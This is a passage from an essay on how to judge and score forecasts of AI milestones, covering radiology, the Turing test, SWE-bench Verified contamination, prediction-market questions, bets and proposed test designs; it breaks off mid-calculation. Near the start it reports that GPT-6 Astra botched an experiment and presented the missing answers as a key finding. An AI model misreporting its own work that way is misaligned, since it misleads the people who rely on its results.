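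Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65% of the items on the grading lists. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, count that as failure, since Epoch would have rejected every result or sent it back for changes. In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do.

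Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the test in November with newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of ordinary benchmarks. Again, no model fully met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models reached contractor level at analyzing a data center, so a milestone comparing AI with contractors would have had a different result on that task.

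A model can average 82% without fully succeeding at any task, because a piece of work usually has to meet every important requirement. If a task had ten requirements and a model had an independent 82% chance of meeting each, it would meet all ten only 14% of the time. Real failures tend to cluster, so the true figure could be quite different, but an average score is a poor guide to how often someone can use the work as it is.

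The finding that AI did not fully meet the standard on any task also depends partly on how Epoch selects the tasks. Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates that step. Dropping the tasks AI has mastered makes AI look less capable of the job than it is. Epoch is also one small research organization, and its staff chose the tasks and set the standards.

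| Test | What the AI has to do | Who grades it | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Self-contained office tasks, about 7 hours for a person | Experts who compare it with a professional's work | 74% wins or ties (February 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting and law tasks, about 2 hours | An AI with a list of required facts | 75.5% (September 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | Completed freelance projects, about 29 hours | People who compare it with the freelancer's work | 15.8% of projects accepted (July 2026) |
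| Epoch's own work | Tasks that its staff do regularly | Staff, by hand | 82% of requirements, no task fully met (November 2026) |

The required quality matters as much as the choice of tasks. Researchers at MIT took more than 3,000 text-based tasks from the official list of American occupations and collected over 17,000 ratings of AI work from people who do those jobs. At a "minimally sufficient" standard of quality, models in the third quarter of 2025 succeeded at about 65% of tasks that take a person three to four hours, compared with about 50% in spring 2024. If that trend continued, they would succeed 80% to 95% of the time on most text tasks by 2029. It would take several more years for them to almost never fail, or to reach similar success rates at a superior standard.

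These estimates are for models that labs have since replaced, and progress in 2026 may have been faster than the trend. The gap between the standards should stay relevant for longer than the estimates do. A forecaster who predicts when AI will do a task "as well as a professional" could be wrong by several years just because the scorer had a better professional in mind.

### Radiology

In October 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, but said it might take ten, a period that ended in October 2026.

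*CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) describes a system trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays and compares it with four radiologists on 420 images. On a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms, where 1 is perfect, the system scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387. Both the system and the radiologists were given only a single frontal view and no information about the patient. A radiologist at work would often have a side view, older scans and a note of the patient's symptoms.

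Harder tests have produced a wider range of human scores. *Radiology's Last Exam* (Datta and colleagues, 2025) consists of 50 difficult cases, on which qualified radiologists were right 83% of the time, trainees 45% and GPT-5 30%. Two months later Gemini 3 Pro scored 51%, above the trainees but far below the qualified radiologists, so whether it had beaten humans depends on which group is the standard. Models have improved a lot in the year since, so these scores don't show what AI can do now.

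Meanwhile, hospitals kept hiring radiologists. Mousa (2025) reports in *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists* that American training programs offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and that the average radiologist earned $520,000, about 48% more than in 2015. By then, regulators had cleared over 700 AI models for radiology. Lohr (2025) reports in *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* that the number of radiologists at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had grown by 55% since Hinton's forecast.

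One reason is that reading images is only part of a radiologist's job. Mousa cites a study of Canadian hospitals which found that radiologists spent 36% of their time on it. They also decide which scan a patient needs, talk to other doctors, supervise staff and teach. If AI read every image perfectly and for free, and nothing else changed, a hospital would still need about two thirds of its radiologists' hours. Faster reading can also make scans cheaper, and doctors then order more of them.

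AI's higher accuracy alone does not always lead to better diagnoses. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) gave professional radiologists AI predictions for some cases and the patient's history for others. The histories improved their diagnoses, but the AI predictions did not do so consistently. In breast screening, a better division of work between AI and radiologists succeeded. In MASAI, a randomized Swedish trial of about 106,000 women (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), AI determined whether one radiologist or two should read each image and marked suspicious areas. The screening found 29% more cancers, and radiologists had 44% fewer images to read.

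*Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) describes a convention in which researchers call a problem solved when AI working alone beats a human baseline. The Swedish result wouldn't count under this convention, although it saved more work than many results that would. Kulveit and colleagues want evaluators to test people and AI together as well, but they accept that some systems, such as driverless cars, need to be tested alone.

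Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, that he meant only the analysis of images, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. That narrower forecast has some support, since AI did beat radiologists at some specific findings within the ten years. But his forecast was wrong about the occupation, and a student who took the advice in 2016 would have missed out on a very well-paid job.

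### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

AI researchers' forecasts have a similar gap. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines without human help would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others when every occupation would be fully automatable by the same standard, and that forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116.

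These dates are 69 years apart, which is hard to reconcile. If a job is a collection of tasks, then machines that can do every task can do every job, and the two dates should be the same or nearly the same. No respondent contradicted themselves, since different people answered the two questions, but Grace and colleagues assigned respondents to the questions at random, so the two groups should have had similar opinions.

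Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason but mention several possibilities. It may be a framing effect, in which "occupation" brings to mind a whole person at work and "task" something smaller. The relation between tasks and occupations is also open to debate, and a job may involve more than the tasks on a list. The instructions also differed, since only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the people asked about occupations gave a date for all of them, they gave dates for specific ones and had to name one they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest case first may well lead people to give a later date for all occupations.

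People asked about jobs may also have answered a question about adoption instead of feasibility, a possibility already raised for retail work. It is much easier to picture machines that can do each task of a priest or a judge than a society that gives machines those jobs. If people answered that way, part of the 69 years is a forecast about laws and customs.

Part of the gap between benchmark scores and performance on the job may be real. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to hand over three parts of his job to AI in February 2026. He argues that automating one task moves the bottleneck to another. For example, his group prepares for podcast interviews by writing questions in advance. If AI wrote better questions, the hard part would be asking good follow-ups, which no one had thought to list as a task. If so, people who forecast when AI will be able to do a job from the job's known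 tasks will tend to predict too early a date.

This explains why people forecast too early a date for a list of tasks, but it doesn't explain a 69-year gap. Asking follow-up questions is a task too, and the 2047 forecast covers every task, including those nobody has listed yet. The wording of the questions probably explains most of the gap, so neither date reliably measures what researchers believe.

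### Can AI be capable of a job that it isn't doing?

People who think AI is already very capable have a good reply to much of this. Radiologists may keep their jobs because of the law, because insurers and courts want a doctor to be responsible, or because hospitals are slow to change, and none of these reasons depends on whether a machine can read a scan. In 2022, European regulators approved a system called ChestLink to report on healthy chest X-rays with no radiologist involved. American hospitals had different rules, but that didn't make them less capable of using such a system.

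Cost can also hide capability. The Center for AI Safety budgeted up to $150 for Fable 5 on each freelance project. That is cheap compared with $600, but poor value if the client has to reject five projects out of six. Habit matters too. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI?* raises the question of why people still write their own emails if AI can do most hour-long tasks, and underuse is one possible answer.

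Slow deployment doesn't refute a claim that AI can do a job, because law, cost or reluctance may be holding it back. But these explanations are also available when AI can't do the job, and a person who always uses them makes the claim impossible to test. A scorer can learn more from what employers do when they face no legal barrier, have low costs and strongly want to use AI. Epoch AI, which studies AI and can use any model it likes, comes close to this description. It handed over part of its chart-making once a model could usually make an acceptable chart in one try. It still pays a designer for more complicated graphics, on which Fable 5.1 crammed in too much information for a reader to follow.

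## Were the goalposts moved, and who decides?

Skeptics can also make a claim impossible to test by finding a new reason to dismiss every success. People impressed by AI often accuse them of moving the goalposts, or changing what counts as success after the evidence is in. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports one version of this charge from the writer's friend, who thinks most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike.

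The charge of moving the goalposts is sometimes fair, but people use it for three different things. A skeptic may raise the bar to deny a success, for example by asking for a literary translator's skill once AI has matched a bilingual amateur. An enthusiast may lower the bar to claim a success, which is roughly Brooks's complaint about how the meaning of "self-driving" has changed. Or people may learn from a success that the test never measured what they cared about. This third kind of change improves tests, though it can look like cheating to the losing side of an argument.

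One way to tell a moved goalpost from a legitimate objection is to look at what people wrote beforehand. A critic who objected to a test years before any machine passed it isn't making excuses. Another way is to check whether the critic applies the new standard to people. *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* (2026), a comment published in *Nature* in February, criticizes skeptics for "always predicting failure just beyond current achievements". It sorts the evidence for intelligence into tiers, the highest of which requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Few humans achieve these, as Johnson of UC San Diego explains, so anyone who says AI isn't intelligent until it reaches that tier would have to say the same of nearly all people.

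The same test score can be good evidence of a person's abilities but poor evidence of a machine's. Human abilities tend to come together, so a person who passes a bar exam can usually also read a letter and remember a client's name. A machine that passes may lack those other abilities. A critic can therefore reasonably treat people and machines differently, but should be able to say which missing ability the test does not measure.

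### The Turing test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then says which is which. He forecast that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes.

Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen of UC San Diego ran the game with nearly 500 people and released their results in 2025. Interrogators chatted with a person and an AI side by side for five minutes. In some rounds the AI had instructions to play a shy young person who used slang. The table gives the results from UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, which covers the study's 2026 publication in a scientific journal. The last column applies Turing's figure.

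| System | Interrogators chose it as the human | Interrogators were right | Right 70% of the time or less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, playing a character | 73% | 27% | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 405B, playing a character | 56% | 44% | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 405B, no character | 38% | 62% | Yes |
| GPT-4.5, no character | 36% | 64% | Yes |
| ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s | 23% | 77% | No |
| GPT-4o | 21% | 79% | No |

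Jones and Bergen used a stricter standard than Turing's figure. A machine passes their test if interrogators choose it about as often as they choose the real person, allowing for chance. Both models that played a character passed. The same models also met Turing's figure without playing a character, about 25 years later than he had forecast. His figure is low enough that ELIZA, which works by matching keywords, missed it by only seven points.

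In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, a discussion of the result on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter wanted to raise the bar and withhold the verdict until AI had passed a much tougher version of the test. The commenter had easily unmasked an AI by asking how many words were in a sentence. After another reader quoted Turing's terms, the commenter agreed that AI had passed, but still preferred the tougher test as a sign of general intelligence. That position is consistent, because a test can be worth setting even if it isn't the one Turing described.

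Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, argue for keeping the test and making it harder. In their simple version, people chatted with an AI for two minutes and then said whether it was human. In the enhanced version, they had five minutes, a real person to compare it with, a quiz on the instructions, and a bonus for a correct answer. When the AI was told to act human, people were right 44% of the time in the simple test (18 of 41) and 71% in the enhanced one (22 of 31).

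So the conditions matter a great deal. But the AI was Llama 3.2 1B, about 400 times smaller than the Llama model that Jones and Bergen tested, so the experiment can't show that a leading model would fail. Even this small model came close to Turing's figure. If one more of the 31 people had guessed wrong, the interrogators would have been right 68% of the time.

Rahimov and colleagues also say that a machine should never score above 50%, because a perfect imitation could only tie with a person, and that GPT-4-class results above this level point to a badly run experiment. They have a point about imitation. Interrogators who choose GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time can't tell which one is human, but they are responding to some real difference between the two, since reversing every guess would have made them right 73% of the time. The model was good at deceiving people, which the game rewards,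 but it was not indistinguishable from them.

It is also hard to treat the game as a measure of intelligence, because the real people lost to GPT-4.5 73% of the time and nobody concludes that they were less intelligent than the model. Bergen says that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness", and that the models won partly by making the kinds of mistakes a person would make.

Marcus, in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, calls it a test of human gullibility. He said much the same in 2014, when a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy fooled some judges, and he cites two researchers who in 1995 rejected the test as a goal for AI. In 2014 he also proposed a replacement, in which a machine would watch a television program it had not seen, answer questions about it, and be compared with a person also watching for the first time. His objection therefore passes both checks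 for telling a discovery about the test from an excuse, since it was on record long before 2025 and holds people and machines to the same standard.

Marcus's other complaint, that the study set the bar "artificially low", is weaker. He may be right that a trained judge with hours to spend would not be fooled, but Turing's forecast was about an average interrogator with five minutes.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell also expected the Turing test to lose its standing. She wrote in *Science* in August 2024 that it would probably become "another casualty of our shifting conceptions of intelligence" (quoted in *What I Read*, 2024). In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) separates two easily confused disputes: whether language models have passed the test, and whether passing is a sign of intelligence. Only the first matters for a forecast that AI will pass.

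### When a benchmark's maker gives it up

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of AI programming. It has 500 tasks, each based on a real bug report or feature request from one of 12 public Python projects. The AI sees the report or request and the code from before the fix, and writes a change. Hidden tests then check whether the change works. OpenAI built it in 2024 from an earlier benchmark, after three experts checked each task for fairness.

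In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and asked other labs to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to two problems that distort the scores in opposite directions.

One problem is that the tests reject correct work. OpenAI picked 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six experienced engineers review each. The engineers found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In one, the hidden tests require a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentions, so a programmer who solved the problem but used a different name would fail.

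The other reason is that the models had been trained on the answers. The projects are public, so their code and fixes end up in training data. OpenAI used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. Each reproduced details of at least some of the fixes or task descriptions, sometimes word for word. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone.

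The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark. If nobody could solve them without inside knowledge, a programmer who lacked it would score at most 83.6%. The best published score had reached 80.9%, so a further rise could well have come from memory instead of skill.

OpenAI's change of standard looks like a case of people learning that a test was bad. It is reasonable to ask whose interests the change served, since it came after the fact and OpenAI sells models that compete on the benchmark. But OpenAI published examples that other people can check, and its objection applies to people too, since a human who had never seen the fix would also fail to guess the function's name. Epoch AI came to a similar view and labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page, *SWE-bench Verified*.

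Later doubts about a coding benchmark don't invalidate earlier forecasts of its scores. Someone who predicted a score of 80% by the end of 2025 was right, because the prediction was about the score. But they can no longer say that the score shows AI can fix 80% of the bugs a working programmer meets.

The audit also shows how much reviewers can miss, since three experts had approved each of those 82 tasks in 2024. The later reviewers knew that a strong model kept failing on the tasks and could look for the reason, so the gap between the two groups probably overstates how much two fresh panels would disagree.

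### A forecast that depends on a discontinued contest

In January 2020, Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus when a single AI system would be able to do all of the following:

- pass, reliably, a Turing test as demanding as the one for the Loebner Prize's silver medal
- score at least 90% on a set of Winograd questions, which test whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to
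- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from images of the pages
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms with less than 100 hours of play.

The Metaculus community's estimate for when human-like AI would arrive started at about 2050, then moved to 2042 and later to January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. At the end of October 2025, the estimate was October 2027.

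The Loebner Prize was an annual contest for chatbots. It was last held in 2019, in a format without judges, and no program ever won the silver medal. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* describes the 2018 finals, in which four judges each questioned one program and one person for 25 minutes. A program had to fool half the judges to win silver. If a program were so good that each judge could only toss a coin, its chance of fooling at least two of the four would be

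$$1-\frac{1+4}{2^4}=\frac{11}{16}\approx 69\%$$

A perfect imitation would therefore miss the medal nearly a third of the time, so one contest would have been weak evidence of whether a system could pass "reliably".

Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) depended on the medal itself, and it closed in March 2025 as "Ambiguous". The question about weakly general AI avoided this outcome because it requires only a test of the same type, but a scorer now has to imagine how a contest that no longer exists would have gone. Metaculus administrators later said that they read the criterion as a hostile test by reasonably well-informed judges, because judges in past contests had asked Winograd questions. Forecasters who had pictured casual judges might feel that this made the test harder to pass.

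In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, counted three of the four criteria as met, with only the Atari game left. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), which relays his post, he credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd questions and GPT-4 with the SAT. But the question requires one system to meet all the criteria. It also requires informed judges for the Turing test, and Jones and Bergen's interrogators were students and paid volunteers. The first problem may hardly matter in practice, because a current model should do well on both the SAT and the Winograd questions. Settling the second would require running the Turing test with informed judges.

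If people dispute the outcome, the question's author and two AI experts will decide by majority vote, according to rules reproduced in Our World in Data (2023). This guarantees an answer, but the author chooses both experts.

### Bets

A bet gives both sides a reason to agree on terms before either knows who will win. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* explains that the Long Now Foundation, which hosts the bet, will arrange its own test and that no other test counts. Jones and Bergen's result therefore can't settle the bet. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, put the same bet to Metaculus users, who gave Kurzweil an 85% chance in late October 2025.

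Clear terms don't prevent disputes if someone is in a hurry. In June 2022 Scott Alexander, the blogger who graded the AI Impacts surveys, bet a reader called Vitor $100 about image generators. At the time, the best ones tended to jumble complicated requests. Alexander wrote five such prompts, including one for a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. He would win if, by June 2025, an AI could get at least three of them completely right, with ten tries at each.

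Three months later, in September 2022, Alexander announced that he had won, using pictures from Google's Imagen. Imagen would not draw people at the time, so the requests used robots instead. Vitor and many readers objected to the robots and to details in the pictures, and Alexander withdrew the claim. He had loosened the terms slightly, which was easy to see because they were written down. In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o image generator handled the original requests, and the bet was settled in his favor.

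Drawing a raven with a key is easy to check. The bet that Miles Brundage and Gary Marcus made at the end of 2024 will be much harder to judge. It covers ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, in the opinion of a panel of judges. If he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. If he loses, he gives $20,000. At those odds, Brundage breaks even only if his chance of winning is

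$$p=\frac{20{,}000}{20{,}000+2{,}000}\approx 91\%$$

Some of the tasks leave little room for argument, such as writing legal briefs without inventing any cases. Three others, though, require books worthy of a Pulitzer, screenplays worthy of an Oscar and scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel. Brundage needs eight of the ten tasks to win, so even if AI completes the other seven, someone must also judge that its work meets at least one of these three standards.

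### Marking your own forecasts

Brundage also had to judge an ambiguous forecast of his own. In early 2017 he gave a 60% chance of progress in the game StarCraft through deep learning, and wrote that he expected one of the top three programs in an annual competition to use it. The fourth-place program used it. Brundage admitted that his wording left it unclear whether a top-three place was required or was just one example of progress. He could have called the forecast true because there had been progress on parts of the game, but he called it false, though only barely.

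That choice made his score only slightly worse. His 11 scored forecasts give a Brier score of about 0.21 (he reported 0.22), and counting the StarCraft forecast as true would have lowered it to 0.19.

Brundage had made three forecasts about scores on Atari games, and all three came true. But Marc Bellemare, an expert on Atari research whom he consulted, pointed out that the best results had used far more computing power than earlier ones. Bellemare thought the forecasts would have failed if computing power had been kept equal. Brundage hadn't mentioned computing power in 2017, so he still counted the forecasts as correct and reported the caveat. If he had counted all three as wrong, his score would have been 0.30, which is worse than he would have got by saying 50% every time.

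He had planned to have outsiders judge one forecast, about "really impressive" progress in transfer learning, where an AI applies what it has learned to a new task. One way the forecast could come true was if seven out of ten experts, chosen by someone else, agreed that there had been such progress. In the end there wasn't time to poll ten experts, so he asked one, who estimated what the others would say.

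He also gave even odds that an AI would beat a professional StarCraft player by the end of 2018. AlphaStar did so that December, but DeepMind did not reveal it until late January, so anyone who scored the forecast on New Year's Day would have got it wrong.

Brundage graded himself fairly harshly, while Ray Kurzweil was more generous to himself than independent scorers were. In 1999 Kurzweil published a long list of predictions for 2009, and in 2010 he reviewed 147 and judged 86% to be entirely or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, later had volunteers grade much the same predictions, and they rated fewer than half as true or even weakly true. The two lists divided the predictions somewhat differently, and Kurzweil knew what he had meant, which could have helped him grade accurately but also tempted him to be lenient. But a gap of about 40 percentage points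 is larger than most differences between good and bad forecasters, so a published success rate means little unless readers know who did the grading.

### Asking a panel

A forecaster can ask many judges instead of relying on one. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has more than 300 experts and 60 superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting contests. Most of its questions depend on something anyone can look up or measure. For a few, panelists predict what the panel itself will say later, a method called intersubjective resolution.

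In one such question, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer, finds new cures for cancer and outcompetes any human software engineer. The panelists then predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match for reality at the end of 2030. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. The institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

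A critic objected on the Effective Altruism Forum in November 2025 that a share of votes is not a probability. A candidate who is forecast to get 55% of the vote does not necessarily have a 55% chance of winning. In early December the institute reworded its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

The difference can be large. Suppose that one forecaster sees a 23% chance of a transformation so obvious that every panelist votes for "rapid", and otherwise expects no such votes. Another is certain that progress will be middling and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid anyway. Both expect an average share of 23%, but the second sees no chance at all that most of the panel will choose "rapid". At the other extreme, if $S$ is the share who choose it, a general rule about averages limits the chance of a majority:

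$$P(S\ge 0.5)\le\frac{0.23}{0.5}=46\%$$

If the expected share is 23%, the chance of a majority could be anywhere from zero to 46%. Even that range assumes people answered with an average. Someone who thought a dramatic transformation was 51% likely might reasonably have answered 51%, or 100% as the most likely share.

One of the report's authors defended the method by pointing out that it lets the institute reward accurate answers to a question that can't be settled any other way. The panel will produce a number on a known date, so the question can't be resolved as "Ambiguous" for lack of a contest. With hundreds of votes, one judge's stake in the outcome or odd reading of a phrase also has little effect.

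But a vote may not show why people disagree. The critic thought even the slow scenario described something close to human-level AI, and complained that panelists had no slower option. The report's author answered that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived. The critic and these people were reading the same paragraph and looking at the same technology. In 2030, two panelists could agree on everything AI can do and still vote differently, and readers of the published share couldn't tell this from a disagreement about the facts.

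Uneven progress makes the choice harder. In the slow scenario, scientific breakthroughs still come almost entirely from human-run labs, and household robots can unload some dishwashers but not as fast as most people. By the end of 2026, AI had far exceeded this scenario in mathematics, but robots were still slow at folding laundry. A panelist has to weigh the progress in mathematics against the slower progress in household robotics, with no instruction except to choose the best match overall.

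The panel also answered a question about mathematics that needs much less interpretation. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would "substantially assist" in solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Marcus and Alpöge may disagree with others about who deserves credit for the Riemann proof, but nobody in that argument denies that Claude helped substantially.

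## What would a milestone that can be scored look like?

Most of the disputes so far have been about questions that somebody could have settled in 2016, when nobody knew which answer would help their side. Examples include whether AI has to match an amateur or a professional translator, and whether a driverless truck may ask a person for help. Settling these questions in advance won't prevent every argument, but more of the remaining arguments will be about AI rather than wording.

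### What the author has to decide

| Decision | A failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| Which system, and what people may do to help it | A car counts as driving itself although nobody outside the company knows how often people help it |
| How to choose the tasks | Scorers pick the languages or documents that suit their verdict |
| Which people AI has to match | One scorer compares AI with a bilingual friend and another with a professional |
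| The measure and the winning margin | A lead of one point, well within the noise, passes for a win |
| Cost and speed | A robot that needs two minutes per shirt counts as the equal of a shop employee |
| The date, and what evidence counts | A lab succeeds in December and announces it in January, after the scoring |
| The judge | The forecaster marks their own forecast |
| What happens if the test disappears | The question ends as "Ambiguous", like the one on the Loebner medal |
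| What happens if nobody tries | A lack of interest in Angry Birds passes for a lack of ability |

A milestone needs rules about cost and the number of attempts because a computer can easily try again. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) sets out the rules for a forecasting survey about 2025 run by the AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress. The rules differed between benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, the survey accepted only one attempt per task, since a working programmer can't check several versions against the hidden tests. That excluded OpenAI's o3 score of 71.7%, its best of five attempts, and left 62% as the best qualifying score. On RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine learning problems, the survey accepted the best of 128 attempts because all 128 together cost less than the human experts.

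A milestone can also define the human comparison more precisely than the 2016 survey did, which asked when machines would do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". For new respondents in 2019, Zhang and colleagues changed this to doing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than "the median human paid to do that task". The new wording specifies which human machines must outperform, and a few difficult tasks can't delay the whole milestone. But it doesn't explain how to count tasks. As a group, the new respondents gave a 50% chance of reaching the milestone by 2060, compared with 2058 for the old wording in 2016, so respondents may not have paid much attention to the difference.

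A single deadline can make a good forecast look bad. If someone gives an event an 80% chance of happening by July 7 and it happens on July 14, they get the same score as if it had never happened. Zhang and colleagues give this problem as a reason to use a full curve of probabilities. A simpler fix is to ask for the probability that the event will happen by the end of each year from 2027 to 2031 and average the five scores, so that a week's delay affects at most one of them.

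An independent judge helps less if readers can't see the evidence. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration of its research by AI. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the threshold is met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, investigated with unusually deep access, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers. Cotra, who works at METR but not on that project, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic said only that it "may imminently" do so, and outsiders have no way to tell whether it already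 has.

If it's possible that nobody will attempt a task, the question writer can ask how likely a serious attempt is by the deadline and, separately, how likely such an attempt is to succeed. The first question can be scored whatever happens, but the second can be scored only if somebody tries. This biases the record toward successes, because companies prefer to enter tests they expect to pass.

The author should also say what the question is for. A question about whether an incident in the South China Sea will cause loss of life would resolve "yes" if a warship accidentally ran over a fishing boat. A sentence about the intended meaning lets the judge reject such cases.

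### One question for each stage

The 2016 survey covered only feasibility, a stage that nobody can observe. An author could instead ask for a separate date for each of four observable stages. The table applies these stages to folding laundry.

| Stage | What would count |
|---|---|
| Shown once | A robot folds a mixed basket as fast and as neatly as the median shop employee, and its makers say how many tries it took |
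| Shown reliably | It does so with at least 95 of 100 baskets that somebody outside the company has filled |
| Offered for sale | Any shop can rent a robot that meets the reliable standard for less than an employee's wage |
| Widely used | Such robots fold at least a quarter of the clothes in a named country's large clothing chains |

NASA has long done something similar by rating technology on a readiness scale that runs from early research to use on a real mission. The roboticist Rodney Brooks recommended the idea in a discussion with Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*. He said people had used "very fuzzy" terms for how good a technology was, and that a few explicit labels changed how they thought.

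The stages also make careless forecasts easier to spot. A robot can't reach a later stage without having reached the earlier ones, so a forecast is inconsistent if it gives a later stage a higher probability than an earlier one for the same date. For this to hold, the third stage must include the second stage's standard, because companies often sell a machine before it is reliable, as Weave does with its home robot.

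Two people who seem to disagree about AI may disagree about only one stage. If one expects hospitals to keep all their radiologists and the other expects AI to outperform radiologists, they may still give the same date for "shown reliably" but dates decades apart for "widely used".

### The three milestones, rewritten

The versions below are illustrations, written for the "shown reliably" stage. The numbers are open to argument, and nobody has tried these tests.

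Translation:

> By December 31, 2028, one AI system translates written text about as well as bilingual adults who have never trained or worked as translators. The test has 800 new passages of about 200 words each. They cover Modern Standard Arabic, Chinese, Czech, French, Hindi, Japanese, Russian and Spanish, into and out of English, with equal numbers of news reports, business letters, contracts, product instructions and stories. Paid amateurs who have passed an advanced exam in both languages translate them with a dictionary but no translation software. The AI gets one attempt, nobody edits its work, and it costs no more than the amateurs' wages. Professional translators must choose the better version without knowing which is which. No amateur or judge handles more than four passages. The AI passes if the 95% confidence interval for its share of wins, adjusted for amateurs and judges who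 handle more than one passage, lies entirely above 45%.

Driving:

> By December 31, 2030, one company's heavy trucks complete at least 95% of 2,000 freight trips with nobody in the cab. An auditor draws the trips at random from a full year of deliveries by five large American carriers, so that snow, mountains and city streets appear as often as they do in real freight. Each trip runs from one depot's gate to another's. Remote staff may respond to a truck's requests for guidance but may not steer it, and there is at most one person on duty for every 20 trucks. The auditor sees a log of every request. Over all its driverless miles that year, the fleet has significantly fewer injury crashes per mile (at the 5% level) than human truckers on the same kinds of road. Its full cost per mile, including remote staff and insurance, is no higher than that of human truckers.

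Retail:

> By December 31, 2031, machines do the work of sales staff in American shops about as well as people do, and more cheaply. Researchers recruit 80 shops, 20 for each of clothes, electronics, furniture and tools, and choose half of them at random to replace their sales staff with machines for six months. The machines advise customers, fetch and restock goods, take payments, handle returns and keep the shop tidy. A human manager may be present but may not do any of these tasks. The machines pass if sales per visitor and customers' ratings are each shown, with 95% confidence, to be no more than 5% below those in the other 40 shops, and if the machines, their repairs and any remote staff cost less than the wages they replace.

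For all three, a university chosen at the start runs the test, publishes the data and decides the result. If it drops out, a second university takes over with the same written instructions. If no company enters, the scorer records "not attempted" and grades only the separate forecast of whether anyone would try.

The driving milestone deliberately leaves out loading and paperwork. It uses injury crashes because a test based on deaths could take hundreds of millions of miles, according to RAND's calculation. The retail milestone deliberately departs from the 2016 instructions by counting customers who walk out because they don't want a machine to serve them. It counts them because a field trial can't easily separate them from customers who got bad service. Eighty shops may be too few, because sales differ so much from shop to shop.

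### How many comparisons are enough?

Suppose that judges who compare AI and human translations blind would, in the long run, prefer the AI's version 55% of the time. To show that this isn't chance, a test needs enough comparisons to tell 55% from 50%. By the usual standards, it should have a 5% chance of finding a difference that isn't there and an 80% chance of finding one that is. With $p_0=0.5$ and $p_1=0.55$, the number of comparisons is

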